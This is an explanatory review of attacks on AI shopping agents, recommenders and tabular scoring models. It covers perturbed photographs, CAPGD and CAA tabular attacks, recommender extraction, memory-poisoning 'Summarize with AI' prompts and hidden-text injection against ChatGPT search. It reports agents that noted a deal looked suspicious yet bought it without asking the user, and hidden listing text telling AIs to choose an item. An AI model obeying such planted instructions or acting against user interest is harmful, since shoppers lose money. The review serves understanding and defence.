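L_action is low when the model is likely to click on the expensive item. The altered photograph has the embedding e, the original has e₀, and c is the average embedding of 500 low-cost goods such as notebooks and plastic containers. The part in brackets favours embeddings that are closer to c and further from e₀. With λ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the two objectives together succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 45% for the click objective alone and 39% for the embedding objective alone.

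Each of the 200 test scenarios paired an item costing $200 to $2,000 with one costing $10 to $50. With full access to the models, the attack made Mobile-Agent-v2 choose the expensive item in 82% of scenarios and AppAgent in 79%. With unaltered photographs, both made this mistake only 4% of the time. In the simplified transfer test, the attack using an ensemble of surrogates succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini-1.5-Pro and 35% on Claude-3.5-Sonnet, all 2024 versions.

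In one of the models, the share of attention on the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11, while the share on the picture rose from 0.32 to 0.58. This fits PRAC's results, though neither experiment rules out other causes. When agents explained their wrong choices, they most often acknowledged the high price but still described the item as basic or good value. In other cases, they ignored the price or matched it to the wrong product. These explanations may not reflect how the model chose.

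Vague requests made the agents easier to mislead. In a separate test, the attack succeeded about 68% of the time when the user set a strict limit of $50, 91% when the user wanted something "budget-friendly", and 95% when the user asked for the best deal quickly. A precise limit also makes it possible to check the choice outside the model. When Qian and Kang added a step that verified the price before the agent acted, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 12%, but the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages also fell, from 96% to 88%.

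### Moving the right words to the front

The seller in *C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, November 2026) has even less access, and never queries the target or adds noise to the photograph or new words to the text. The experiments used recommenders built on vision-language models, not shopping agents, but an agent may compare titles and pictures in much the same way.

These recommenders compress each listing before comparing it with others. Guan and colleagues reasoned that a phrase will influence the ranking if it survives the compression and if the text and the picture support each other. They score each phrase in the listing twice:

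κ = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − V)

χ = A_text · A_vis

C measures how central the phrase is to the text, and V measures how strongly the matching part of the picture stands out. A_text depends on where the phrase appears, with 1.0 for the title and 0.5 for the body, and A_vis measures how well the phrase fits the whole picture. If "brushed steel" has a C of 0.3 and a V of 0.6, κ is 0.72, which is higher than either, so a phrase can score well on κ through the text or the picture. But χ is a product, so a phrase needs support from both to score well on it. The method ranks the phrases on each score and picks the one with the best combined rank.

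It then moves that phrase to the front of the text, deletes less useful words, and may brighten the photograph or crop it around the matching feature. Because it adds no words, the result is milder than many rewritten listings. However, it also deletes words with a negative tone. If it removed "scratched" from a second-hand kettle's title, the title would mislead the buyer even though it contained no false words.

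On VIP5, a research recommender, the edited items reached the top 20 for about 27% of users on a dataset of short videos, 3% to 6% on beauty products and 3% to 11% on sports goods, up from zero before the attack. But each user's list held only about 100 candidates, so a random order would put an item in the top 20 about 20% of the time. The items started at zero because the researchers chose ones that the recommender ranked low. On the video dataset, fifteen other attacks also raised the figure to between 15% and 20%, which suggests that almost any disturbance would have helped. The new method clearly did better than those, but much of its apparent gain may come from moving low-ranked items to roughly random positions.

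The samples were also small, with 6 to 14 target items per dataset. The same edited listings reached the top 20 for 5% to 19% of users on Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with a different image encoder. Three filters designed to catch unusual content made almost no difference on the video dataset, probably because the edits were just ordinary cropping and reordered words.

### Results by access and model

The results below measure different things. The agents in the mock shop chose among five products, the agents in the price test chose between two, and the recommenders only had to place an item in the top 20.

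| Study | Attacker's access | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Public CLIP encoders | Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 | All six switched in one watch comparison; no success rate |
| Seip and Hein | Full access to the model | Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL, EvoCUA | Target chosen: 20.7% to 83.7% |
| Seip and Hein | Full access to three other models | Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-nano | Within a few points of the unaltered photograph |
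| Qian and Kang | Full access and the page layout | Mobile-Agent-v2, AppAgent | Expensive item chosen: 4% to 79–82% |
| Qian and Kang | Other models and the page layout | GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro, Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Expensive item chosen: 2% to 35–41% |
| Guan and colleagues | Public CLIP encoders, no queries | VIP5 | In top 20 of about 100: 0% to 3–27% |

The closed models in these tests date from April 2026 or earlier. Newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were tested on a much simpler trick, may not have the same weaknesses.

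### An obviously fake deal

On 14 and 15 November 2026, a writer for Search Engine Journal had nine models shop for Christmas presents in 6,156 trials. Each trial offered ten invented listings in the format that Shopify uses to send product data to AI agents. The model could search the listings, ask the user a question and buy. In 3,240 of the trials, one listing was a fake deal, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price that was a fifth to a quarter of the other listings' prices. For example, the fake scented candle cost $6 and was rated 5.0 in 39,000 reviews, while the other candles cost $24 to $40.

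The models bought the fake on 37% of the trips that included it. The table gives the rate for each model, based on about 360 trips.

| Model | Bought the fake deal |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | 60% |

Each company's top model did better than its cheaper ones, but Claude Sonnet did nearly as badly as Claude Haiku, so paying for a better model doesn't guarantee a much better result. The write-up gives no version numbers for the Claude models. Its author doesn't know why Claude Opus never bought the fake, but guesses that Anthropic trained it to watch for such deals.

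The user's request strongly affected how often the models bought the fake. They bought it on 19% of trips when the user stated no preference, 40% when the user wanted the very best and 53% when the user wanted the best value. They also bought it 65% of the time when it came first in the list and 34% of the time when it came anywhere else, so a seller who could raise the listing's rank would make the models more likely both to find the fake and to buy it.

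The models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. They asked the user a question in only ten of the 315 cases, always about slipper size. A rule that made the agent ask the user whenever it expressed doubt would have caught at most those 137 purchases, about 11% of the 1,202 fakes the models bought. The count of 315 may be too low, since some of the models don't show their reasoning.

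Hidden commands, by contrast, hardly worked. One listing in every set carried a note, invisible to people, that told AI systems to choose it. The models bought that listing on 14 of the 6,156 trips, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made all 14 purchases. A seller would have gained far more from a false rating and price than from a hidden command.

This is one author's test on six kinds of present, so the thousands of trips are mostly repeats of a few choices. It also used the models directly, while consumer apps may add their own checks. The differences between models within this test are still much too large to be chance.

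### Why better eyesight would not catch the fake

Robust perception means that a small change to a picture causes only a small change in the model's representation of it. For a photograph x and any perturbation δ within the budget, the embedding f(x + δ) should stay close to f(x). An agent using such a model would still identify the $50 watch as a $50 watch, but it would also buy the fake candle, because it would correctly read the price and rating in the false listing. Robustness should not make an agent ignore the difference between $6 and $30, because an agent that did so would be useless for shopping.

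The price check that worked well for Qian and Kang would not help either. It worked because the page displayed the true price and the photograph had distracted the agent from it. The fake candle's low price is the bait, so a program that compared it with the user's budget would approve the purchase. To catch the fake, the agent would need evidence that the seller didn't write, such as reviews tied to confirmed purchases or a record of whether the shop delivers what it sells. That evidence might not catch the disguised watch, which could have a truthful price and come from a shop with a genuine sales record.

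An agent could refuse any price far below the rest, but it would then miss real clearance sales, and a dishonest shop could get around the rule by charging half the usual price instead of a fifth. The November test used only extreme fakes, so it doesn't show whether Claude Opus would also have rejected a candle at $15 with a rating of 4.9.

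## How do changed customer records and click histories alter a score?

The fake candle listing fooled a shopping agent with only a false price and a false rating. Scoring models take records made up of such fields as input. A record has too few fields for tiny changes to add up as they do in a photograph, so an attacker has to make large changes to a few fields, and there are other fields the attacker cannot change.

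### A lead with a false job title

Suppose a software company scores its leads with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted fields and turns the total into a probability:

z = −2 + 0.8 × seniority + 0.3 × pricing-page visits

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Seniority is 0 for junior staff, 1 for managers and 2 for directors. A junior employee who has opened the pricing page twice has z = −1.4 and a score of 0.20. A false record that lists a director with five visits to the page has z = 1.1 and a score of 0.75. If the sales team calls every lead that scores at least 0.6, it will call the lead in the false record.

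But the company's server counts the visits rather than taking the number from a form. If its log shows two visits, the false job title alone gives z = 0.2 and a score of 0.55, which is below the threshold. A test that let the attacker rewrite both fields would exaggerate the danger.

The log stops people from claiming visits they never made, but they can still raise their scores by making real ones. Someone who falsely claims to be a director reaches a score of 0.62 with one more visit. Someone who admits to being junior would need nine visits, which a simple script could make in seconds.

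### Rules that a record must obey

In a photograph, any pixel can take any brightness, and no pixel has to agree with another. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, describe four kinds of constraint on a record:

- The attacker can't change some fields at all, such as a visit count in a server log.
- Each field has limits. A company can't have a negative number of employees.
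- Each field has a type. A job title may come from a fixed list, with nothing between "manager" and "director".
- Some fields have to agree with others. A borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

A company can check each record against such rules before scoring it and reject any that break them. An attack that ignores the rules may therefore produce many records that would fool the model but never reach it.

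The researchers build the rules into an attack by turning each one into a penalty. For the rule that a can't exceed b, the penalty is max(0, a − b). A record with 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2, and changing the number of open accounts to 10 reduces the penalty to zero. The penalty shrinks as the record gets closer to being valid, so an attacker can reduce it step by step.

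### CAPGD and CAA

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, used these penalties to adapt projected gradient descent (PGD) to tables. Their method, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), looks for a changed record x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

L(x) = ℓ(f(x), y) − (sum of the penalties for x)

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is the model's error on it. The attack works as follows:

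1. It starts from the original record, and again from a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of L, takes a step of size η in that direction, and moves the record back inside the budget if necessary.
3. It moves the record three quarters of the way to this new point and adds a quarter of the previous move, which helps to keep it going in a direction that has worked.
4. It repairs any field that a formula determines. If the attack has reduced a $10,000 loan to $9,000, at 1% interest a month over 36 months, the repair changes the monthly instalment from $332.14 to $298.93.
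5. At set checkpoints, it halves η if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased L. It also halves η if the best value of L has stopped improving and η did not change at the previous checkpoint.
6. After ten rounds, it keeps the record with the highest L.

Gradients work poorly when a rule has no smooth form. The full method, constrained adaptive attack (CAA), therefore runs CAPGD first and then tries a slower search, called MOEVA, on the records where CAPGD failed. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates a population of altered records, then selects those that best fool the model with small changes and few broken rules. An attack succeeds only if the final record fools the model, obeys every rule and stays within the budget.

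### Loans in place of leads

No published study appears to have attacked a lead-scoring model this way. The 2023 paper says models for tabular data can be used to predict which customers will leave, but its experiments cover credit, phishing and botnets. Credit and fraud data must therefore substitute for marketing data.

The closest match is a set of 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender. Simonetto and colleagues treated 19 fields under the lender's control as unchangeable and identified ten relationships between fields. They attacked five kinds of neural network, and the table gives the share of bad loans that each network still classified correctly. The last column, from *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), covers networks after adversarial training.

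| Network | No attack | CAPGD | CAA | CAA, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

An older constrained attack, which lacks the repair step and the adaptive step size, hardly affected any of these networks. The repair step mattered most on the loan data, where TabNet recognised 6.3% of bad loans under the full CAPGD attack and 30.4% when the researchers removed the step. The repair made little difference on the other datasets.

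The slower search was necessary for attacking botnet traffic models, where the records had to satisfy 360 relationships. CAPGD alone did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five networks on this data. Adding the search reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero but did not affect two other networks.

All five networks did about equally well on ordinary loans, so a company that chose between them on accuracy alone could easily pick one that fails completely under attack. Adversarial training helped TabTransformer and RLN greatly, but it left STG recognising only 15.6% of bad loans and TabNet recognising none, even without an attack.

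TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark, covers more than 200 neural models on five datasets. It also shows that an attack that ignores the rules is a poor test, because among networks with ordinary training, resistance to such an attack did not predict resistance to one that obeyed the rules. But the benchmark does not include tree models, which many companies still prefer for tabular data.

### How the test changes the verdict

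*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) includes a tree model and compares several ways of testing the same models. In one, the researchers run the attack without enforcing the rules for valid records, then discard the invalid ones. In another, the attack restores important rules, such as the instalment formula, after each step. The strictest version also limits the attacker to fields that a real borrower or card user could influence.

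The table gives the number of valid records for which the attack changed a neural network's decision, averaged over three runs. The budget was the same throughout.

| How the attack treats the rules | Lending Club loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them; invalid records discarded later | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Restores them during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
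| Also leaves protected fields alone | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

The attack in the top row was bad at producing valid loans, so that row alone makes the loan model look almost impossible to fool. The 2,832 successes amount to about a tenth of the test loans, but they include changes in either direction, so some may be good loans that the attack made look bad.

Protecting fields reduced the attacker's success on online payments from 94 records to four but increased it on loans. This is probably because an attacker who leaves the lender's fields alone can't break the rules that link them, so more of the altered loans were valid. Altering the fields that borrowers control, such as income and loan amount, was still enough to change the decision. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on.

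Lead scoring is probably more like the loan case than the payment case. Job title, company size and budget often come straight from a form, and a sales team has good reason to weight them heavily.

FraudBench provides little evidence about false job titles, however. Models usually receive a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for the chosen value. The attacks could change each number by at most 0.1, so the chosen column could fall to 0.9 and another could rise to 0.1. The repair step then picks the column with the largest value, which is always the original one. The successes on loans must therefore have come from small changes to numeric fields, and a borrower who can switch categories could probably alter the score more.

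### Tree models

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record, such as whether a lead has made at least three visits. XGBoost, the tree model in FraudBench, adds up the outputs of many small trees. Its score stays the same as a field changes, then jumps when the field crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so CAPGD can't use it to choose how to change the record.

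Zeng and colleagues instead used Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. They measured the damage by PR-AUC, which is 1 when a model ranks every fraud above every honest record. A random ranking gives a PR-AUC about equal to the share of frauds in the data.

On online payments, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC of the three models under attack, at 0.109, and XGBoost had the lowest, at 0.037. After the researchers discarded invalid records, XGBoost had the highest, at 0.548, and the neural network had the lowest, at 0.432. This second ranking mostly reflects how the models perform without an attack, because discarding invalid records removed most of the attacked ones. The neural network's PR-AUC on untouched payments was 0.433, almost the same as its score after the invalid records were removed.

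Some evidence suggests that trees are harder to fool. On loans, Square Attack changed an average of 290 of XGBoost's decisions and 2,797 of the neural network's. But a different attack, which uses only the model's decisions, lowered XGBoost's PR-AUC on credit card data to 0.002, while Square Attack left it at 0.774. Such attacks don't normally have a fixed budget, so the comparison may understate XGBoost's robustness. Nobody tested XGBoost alone against an attacker who obeyed the rules from the start, although that result would be the most useful to a company using trees.

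Under the strictest test, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on loans from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above its score without an attack. Another defence, clipping unusually large or small values, made no difference, which is unsurprising because the attack changes each value only slightly.

### When people know the scoring rule

These attacks use algorithms to search for weaknesses in a model, but people also respond to a score without one. Few leads see the scoring formula, but most could guess that a director scores higher than a junior employee. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this problem in 2016 under the name strategic classification. In their model, an organisation chooses a rule, and each person then changes their record if they would gain more from a better result than they would lose by making the change.

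An agency that earns $50 for each qualified lead would make any combination of changes that costs less than $50. It would enter a false job title, which is free, and run a script that opens the pricing page, which costs almost nothing.

The company could raise its threshold to allow for exaggeration. If it assumes that everyone overstates their seniority by one level, it can raise the required z by 0.8, which moves the threshold from a score of 0.6 to 0.77. The false director with three visits, who scores 0.62, no longer gets a call, but neither does a real director with five visits, who scores 0.75. The agency can still pass by running its script until the log shows six visits, for a score of 0.80. The higher threshold therefore mainly hurts an honest customer who didn't know how many visits were needed.

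The company would do better to rely on actions that are easy for a real buyer but hard for a fake one, such as replying from a work email address at the named employer. It could also count several visits within a minute as one.

Some responses to a score are real improvements. A borrower who pays off a credit card before applying for a loan has reduced the risk that the lender wants to measure. A lead who returns to the pricing page to compare plans may really be closer to buying. In the basic model of strategic classification, changing a record doesn't change the person's true quality, so the model doesn't cover these cases.

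It is often impossible to tell from the record alone whether pricing-page visits came from a buyer comparing plans or from a script, because both leave the same number in the log. The company can also cause the problem itself, for example by emailing every lead a link to the pricing page. Visits will rise, but the extra visits may have little to do with wanting the product.

### Click-rate predictors

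Advertising systems score records in much the same way. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2025) describes two common predictions, the probability that a user clicks an ad after seeing it and the probability that the user then buys or signs up. Many ad auctions multiply the advertiser's bid by the predicted click rate, so a $2 bid with a predicted rate of 1% is worth two cents per showing. If the advertiser can raise the prediction to 1.5% by changing how it describes the campaign, it can get the same position with a bid of $1.33.

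Such a record consists largely of categories, such as the type of product or the user's device, and the model gives each category an embedding. An attacker can calculate which embedding would raise the score most, but there may be no real category with that embedding. Suppose the best embedding for a product type is (0.6, 0.5) and the nearest real type is at (0.9, 0.1). The attacker has to use the real type and may lose much of the expected gain. An attack that Duan and colleagues published in 2024 handles this by generating fake records and replacing any category that doesn't exist with a close real one.

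False clicks could help such an advantage survive retraining by poisoning a ranker that keeps learning. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) studies this attack.

### Copying a recommender

A sequential recommender predicts what a user will want next from the order of their past clicks or purchases. Its input is a list of item IDs, so an attacker can only add, remove or replace whole items. The attacker needs a surrogate model to choose these changes well.

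Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, built a substitute for the target model without any of the target's training data. They gave the target a history containing one random item and requested its top 100 recommendations. They added one of these to the history and repeated the process until they had a full-length invented history. These histories resembled those of real users because the added items came from the target's recommendations.

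The surrogate then learned to put items in the same order as the target. If the target ranks a lipstick directly above a mascara, the surrogate's error for that pair is

max(0, s_mascara − s_lipstick + 0.5)

where s is the surrogate's score. With scores of 1.0 for the mascara and 1.2 for the lipstick, the order is right, but the gap is smaller than the required margin of 0.5, so the error is 0.3. A second term teaches the surrogate to score all the recommended items above random ones.

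With 5,000 invented histories, the surrogate's top ten shared an average of 5.7 items with the target's, compared with 4.5 with random histories. The match was best for Steam games, slightly worse for MovieLens film ratings, and much worse for Amazon beauty products, which have the sparsest purchase data.

The attacker has to request far more than 5,000 lists of recommendations. Yue and colleagues count each history as one query, but building a history takes a new list for every added item. Each history has 200 items for films and 50 for beauty products, so the attacker has to collect about a million lists for films and 250,000 for beauty products. A shop could notice that much traffic, even if each history looked normal.

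### Adding two items to somebody's history

The attacker next changes a real user's history so that the target item appears in that user's recommendations. They add a placeholder to the end of the history and compute how its embedding should change to favour the target. Then they find the ten real items closest to the changed embedding, try each one on the surrogate and keep the best. They repeat this until they have added ten films or two beauty products. The added items can include the target, but not twice in a row.

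The table gives results for two recommenders on MovieLens, Amazon beauty products and Steam games. The measure is NDCG at 10, which is 1 if the target item ranks first, falls with each lower place and is 0 outside the top ten.

| Data and recommender | Most popular fifth of items | Least popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NARM | 0.202 to 0.987 | 0.005 to 0.701 |
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.217 to 0.981 | 0.008 to 0.760 |
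| Steam, NARM | 0.313 to 0.850 | 0.000 to 0.017 |
| Steam, SASRec | 0.327 to 0.745 | 0.000 to 0.160 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.261 to 0.650 | 0.002 to 0.001 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.246 to 0.825 | 0.009 to 0.557 |

The attack worked best for items that were already popular, although sellers of obscure products have more to gain. For the least popular beauty products, its success depended almost entirely on which recommender it targeted. The evaluation also ranked each item against only 100 random ones, so reaching the top ten was much easier than it would be among all 54,542 beauty products.

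The attacker must first be able to write to another person's history, which is the hardest part of the attack. Yue and colleagues assume that malware provides this access. They also cite an earlier test on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search that used cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another. Each successful intrusion changes only one person's recommendations, and an attacker with malware on a shopper's computer could probably make more money by using it for something other than promoting a product.

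### Less conspicuous additions

Added items can look odd next to the rest of a history. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, therefore prefer items that people often choose together with the target item. Their method scores each candidate by combining this connection with the item's expected effect on the surrogate.

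They also trained the surrogate to match a set of weights that decline by position, with the first item counting about 1.6 times as much as the tenth, instead of matching only the order of the list. For NARM on beauty products, the surrogate's top ten shared 4.7 items with the target's, compared with 3.8 for the older method. But Yue and colleagues originally reported 4.3 for that older method on the same data, so part of the gain may come from a weaker rerun.

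On MovieLens, the new method raised the hit rate of the target items by only about 2.4% over the strongest alternative. With the recommender BERT4Rec, choosing plausible items alone raised the success rate only from 81.7% to 81.9%, while the better surrogate raised it to 83.7%. The method also uses historical logs to find items that go together, although its attacker is supposed to have no training data. A seller could perhaps use a shop's "often bought together" lists as a rough substitute for the logs.

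The case for plausible items thus depends on avoiding detection. The detailed example covers one MovieLens user, who mostly watched films from the 1990s. To promote the 1998 film *Montana*, the older attack added it three times, along with several films from the 1930s. The new attack added mostly films from the 1990s, which fit the user's taste better, but it still included *Montana* twice and repeated two other films. The original history doesn't repeat any film, so a simple check for duplicates would have caught both attacks.

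## What has been seen on live systems, and how far do laboratory results carry over?

The attacks on click histories ran on public datasets, so they didn't change what any real viewer was recommended. Most of the other experiments on recommenders were also offline simulations, in which researchers attack a model on their own computers. This lets them repeat an attack thousands of times and vary one thing at a time, but they have to guess how a real shop would respond.

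Evidence from live systems comes from tests and from real attacks. Researchers and journalists sometimes test commercial products, which shows that an attack can work, but they usually make only a few attempts. Attacks by people with something to sell show which methods are used in practice, but rarely how well they work.

### Use in the wild

Some AI assistants keep notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using this feature to promote themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that note, it may favour the company when the user asks for a supplier weeks later.

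Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found just over 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that add buttons with such links to a website.

The figure of 50 counts distinct texts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether any recommendation changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked on Copilot, its own assistant. The count may also miss many companies, because a button on a web page would show up in this traffic only if somebody emailed its link.

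Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning", but it isn't poisoning in the usual sense, because nobody retrains a model. It is a lasting evasion attack, since the assistant reads the stored note whenever it answers. An assistant can learn to distrust instructions from a web page, such as a command hidden in a product listing, but a request submitted by the user's own click looks like something the user typed.

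Fraudsters have also got fake shops into ChatGPT's answers. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's shopping results, according to Android Authority's summary of a report in The Guardian. Some people who placed orders lost money and exposed their payment details. One clone imitated Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has its own website. According to Futurism, ChatGPT recommended the fraudulent sites when asked for the brand's popular purses and bags.

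These reports are good evidence of harm, but they don't show that the fraudsters were targeting a language model. A site that copies a brand's name and photographs will match a search for that brand anyway, especially once the real site is gone.

Other companies try to influence assistants openly. Search Engine Journal reports an example that Nicholas Thompson shared from an article in The Atlantic. Shopify publishes dozens of lists of the best e-commerce platforms, all ranking itself first, and ChatGPT cites those lists when it recommends Shopify. But Shopify is already well known, so ChatGPT might have recommended it without them. The same article mentions tests by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, in which ChatGPT began citing a page written for AI systems much more often. The effect on business was modest, so a company that counts citations could easily overestimate its gains.

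### Journalists' tests of ChatGPT and Gemini

The Guardian ran an early test in December 2024, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature. Its journalists built a fake page of reviews for a camera and asked ChatGPT about the product. Search Engine Journal reports that they began with a control page without hidden text, and ChatGPT answered normally. They then added text that visitors couldn't see, for example because it was the same colour as the background.

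ChatGPT rated the camera only positively when hidden text included an instruction to do so, even though the page contained negative reviews, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. Hidden text without instructions could also change the answer. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* reports that OpenAI did not comment on the specific case.

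The journalists sent ChatGPT to the page themselves, so they did not test whether a shopper's question would have led it there. Their result also dates from 2024 and may no longer hold. Hidden commands almost never worked in the Christmas shopping test of November 2026, but that test used product data rather than web pages, so it doesn't prove that the weakness has gone.

Later tests published false information without hiding any text. In February 2026, the BBC's Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. The Donut (2026) reports that Gemini and ChatGPT repeated the ranking as fact within 24 hours, while Claude reportedly did not. Even after several articles had explained the trick, it still worked on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

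For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (2025), Makosiewicz invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three false stories about it. Almost every AI tool he tested used some of the false information. But getting a tool to repeat a story about a company when somebody asks about it is much easier than getting it to choose that company's product over a rival's.

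### A deodorant that doesn't exist

The marketer Deana Burke tested that harder task in summer 2026. it-daily's *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* describes how she invented a natural deodorant called Morrowen, bought a domain for $11.25 and built a three-page website in about an hour. She published one post under the brand's name on the newsletter platform Substack, but no fake reviews, and then left the project alone for 30 days. Her story seems to have come out on 5 August in a newsletter from Boys Club (2026).

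Morrowen first appeared in ChatGPT's answers after about three weeks. Burke collected four answers to two narrow questions about skin irritation from ingredients such as baking soda, and ChatGPT listed Morrowen first in all four. In one answer, Morrowen ranked above a real, clinically tested brand.

Morrowen never appeared in answers to 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant is best. Dataiads, which sells product-feed services, reports that the established brand Native came first in 99 of 180 answers to those questions. Before creating Morrowen, Burke had asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for shopping advice about 8,700 times, and Native had appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorant. A new page couldn't displace a brand that so many other pages already recommended, but it had hardly any competition on the narrow questions.

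Morrowen also disappeared from ChatGPT's answers when Burke switched off web search. This suggests that ChatGPT got its information about the brand from the web, not from training. An operator could therefore remove the brand from the answers by excluding the site, without retraining the model.

Accounts of the test disagree about whether the other assistants recommended the brand. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), a short summary of a report in Inc., says that "other LLMs" did. The two more detailed accounts say that Claude and Gemini never did.

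Four out of four is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If ChatGPT recommended Morrowen only half the time, there would still be about a 6% chance that four independent answers all recommended it. Dataiads adds that answers can depend on the account, its history and its memory settings, so somebody would need to repeat the test from several accounts with memory off.

Another reason tests like these can't give a success rate is that successes are more likely to become public, since a journalist whose fake page goes unnoticed has no story. Burke's test is more useful than most because she also reported the questions on which it failed.

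### Getting into the results

A similar trick had a much stronger effect in a simulation. The marketing agency Fractl put an invented company into simulated search results alongside five real competitors, and six of the nine AI models tested recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

The difference from the deodorant test probably comes largely from the search step. An assistant can recommend an unfamiliar product only after its search has found the product's page, so

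P(recommended) = P(found) × P(recommended, given that it was found)

The simulation measures only the last term, because every model's search results included the invented company. If that term is 0.95 but a live search finds the page for one question in a hundred, the assistant will recommend the product less than 1% of the time. For a narrow question that few other pages answer, P(found) could be close to 1, which would explain how a three-page website could come first.

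This comparison is rough because the two tests used different products and questions. But it suggests that a seller would often find it harder to get a page into the model's input than to influence its output once the page is there.

### Altered photographs on marketplaces

None of these cases involves a perturbed product photograph. In the closest test, ChatGPT Atlas chose a candy watch from an edited screenshot of Amazon's results.

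A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that sellers don't use such photographs. Microsoft could find the memory requests because they were written in plain words inside links. A perturbation contains no words to search for, and a shop that has never seen the original photograph can't compare it with the altered one. The seller will keep quiet about the trick, and a shop that discovers it may do the same. A sudden rise in rank also has many innocent explanations, such as a lower price or a competitor running out of stock.

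If 1,000 sellers had tried it, and each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a publicly confirmed case, the chance of no confirmed cases would still be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A better reason to think these attacks are rare is that sellers have easier options. A perturbation requires some skill in machine learning and a good surrogate model, and uploading may destroy it, whereas publishing a false claim takes an hour. The attacks could become more common if somebody sold them as a simple tool, as has already happened with the memory buttons.

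### What offline experiments leave out

Offline experiments on recommenders usually exaggerate what an attack would do in a shop, but some omissions work the other way.

Experiments that leave out ranking stages mostly exaggerate an attack's effect. Liu and Larson put their cold-start item in every user's shortlist, and the insider attack then moved it into the top five for 27% of Amazon users with VBPR. If a retrieval stage had shortlisted the item for only 5% of users, and those users were typical, the figure would have been 1.3%. But the altered photograph might also have helped the item through retrieval. Nie and colleagues showed that attackers who know about several stages can design an attack for all of them.

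Short candidate lists have a similar effect. A beauty product that scores higher than 99% of the others would rank second on average among 100 random rivals, as in the test by Yue and colleagues. In the full catalogue of 54,542 products, about 545 would rank above it, and few shoppers would scroll that far.

A shop's business rules usually work against the attacker too. A shop may hide out-of-stock products, limit how many items one seller can have on a page, or require a minimum rating. It may also reserve the best positions for advertisements, so an item ranked first appears halfway down the screen. An offline test that ignores these rules overestimates the attack's effect. But a rule that gives new products extra exposure, so the shop can learn whether people like them, helps an attacker whose item has no history.

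Faint pixel patterns succeed more often in offline tests that skip image processing than they would on a live system, unless the attacker designed them to survive the processing. Skipping it should make little difference to results for captions or stickers, which have to remain visible to work.

In most experiments, competitors' listings don't change. In a real shop, competitors cut prices, add products and copy whatever seems to work. If 60 kettle sellers all alter their photographs, at most 20 can be in the top 20, and many will have gained nothing. An attack that only one seller uses in the laboratory would therefore probably do worse over several months in a real shop. Shoppers could still be worse off, because the ranking would depend more on the quality of the alterations and less on the quality of the kettles.

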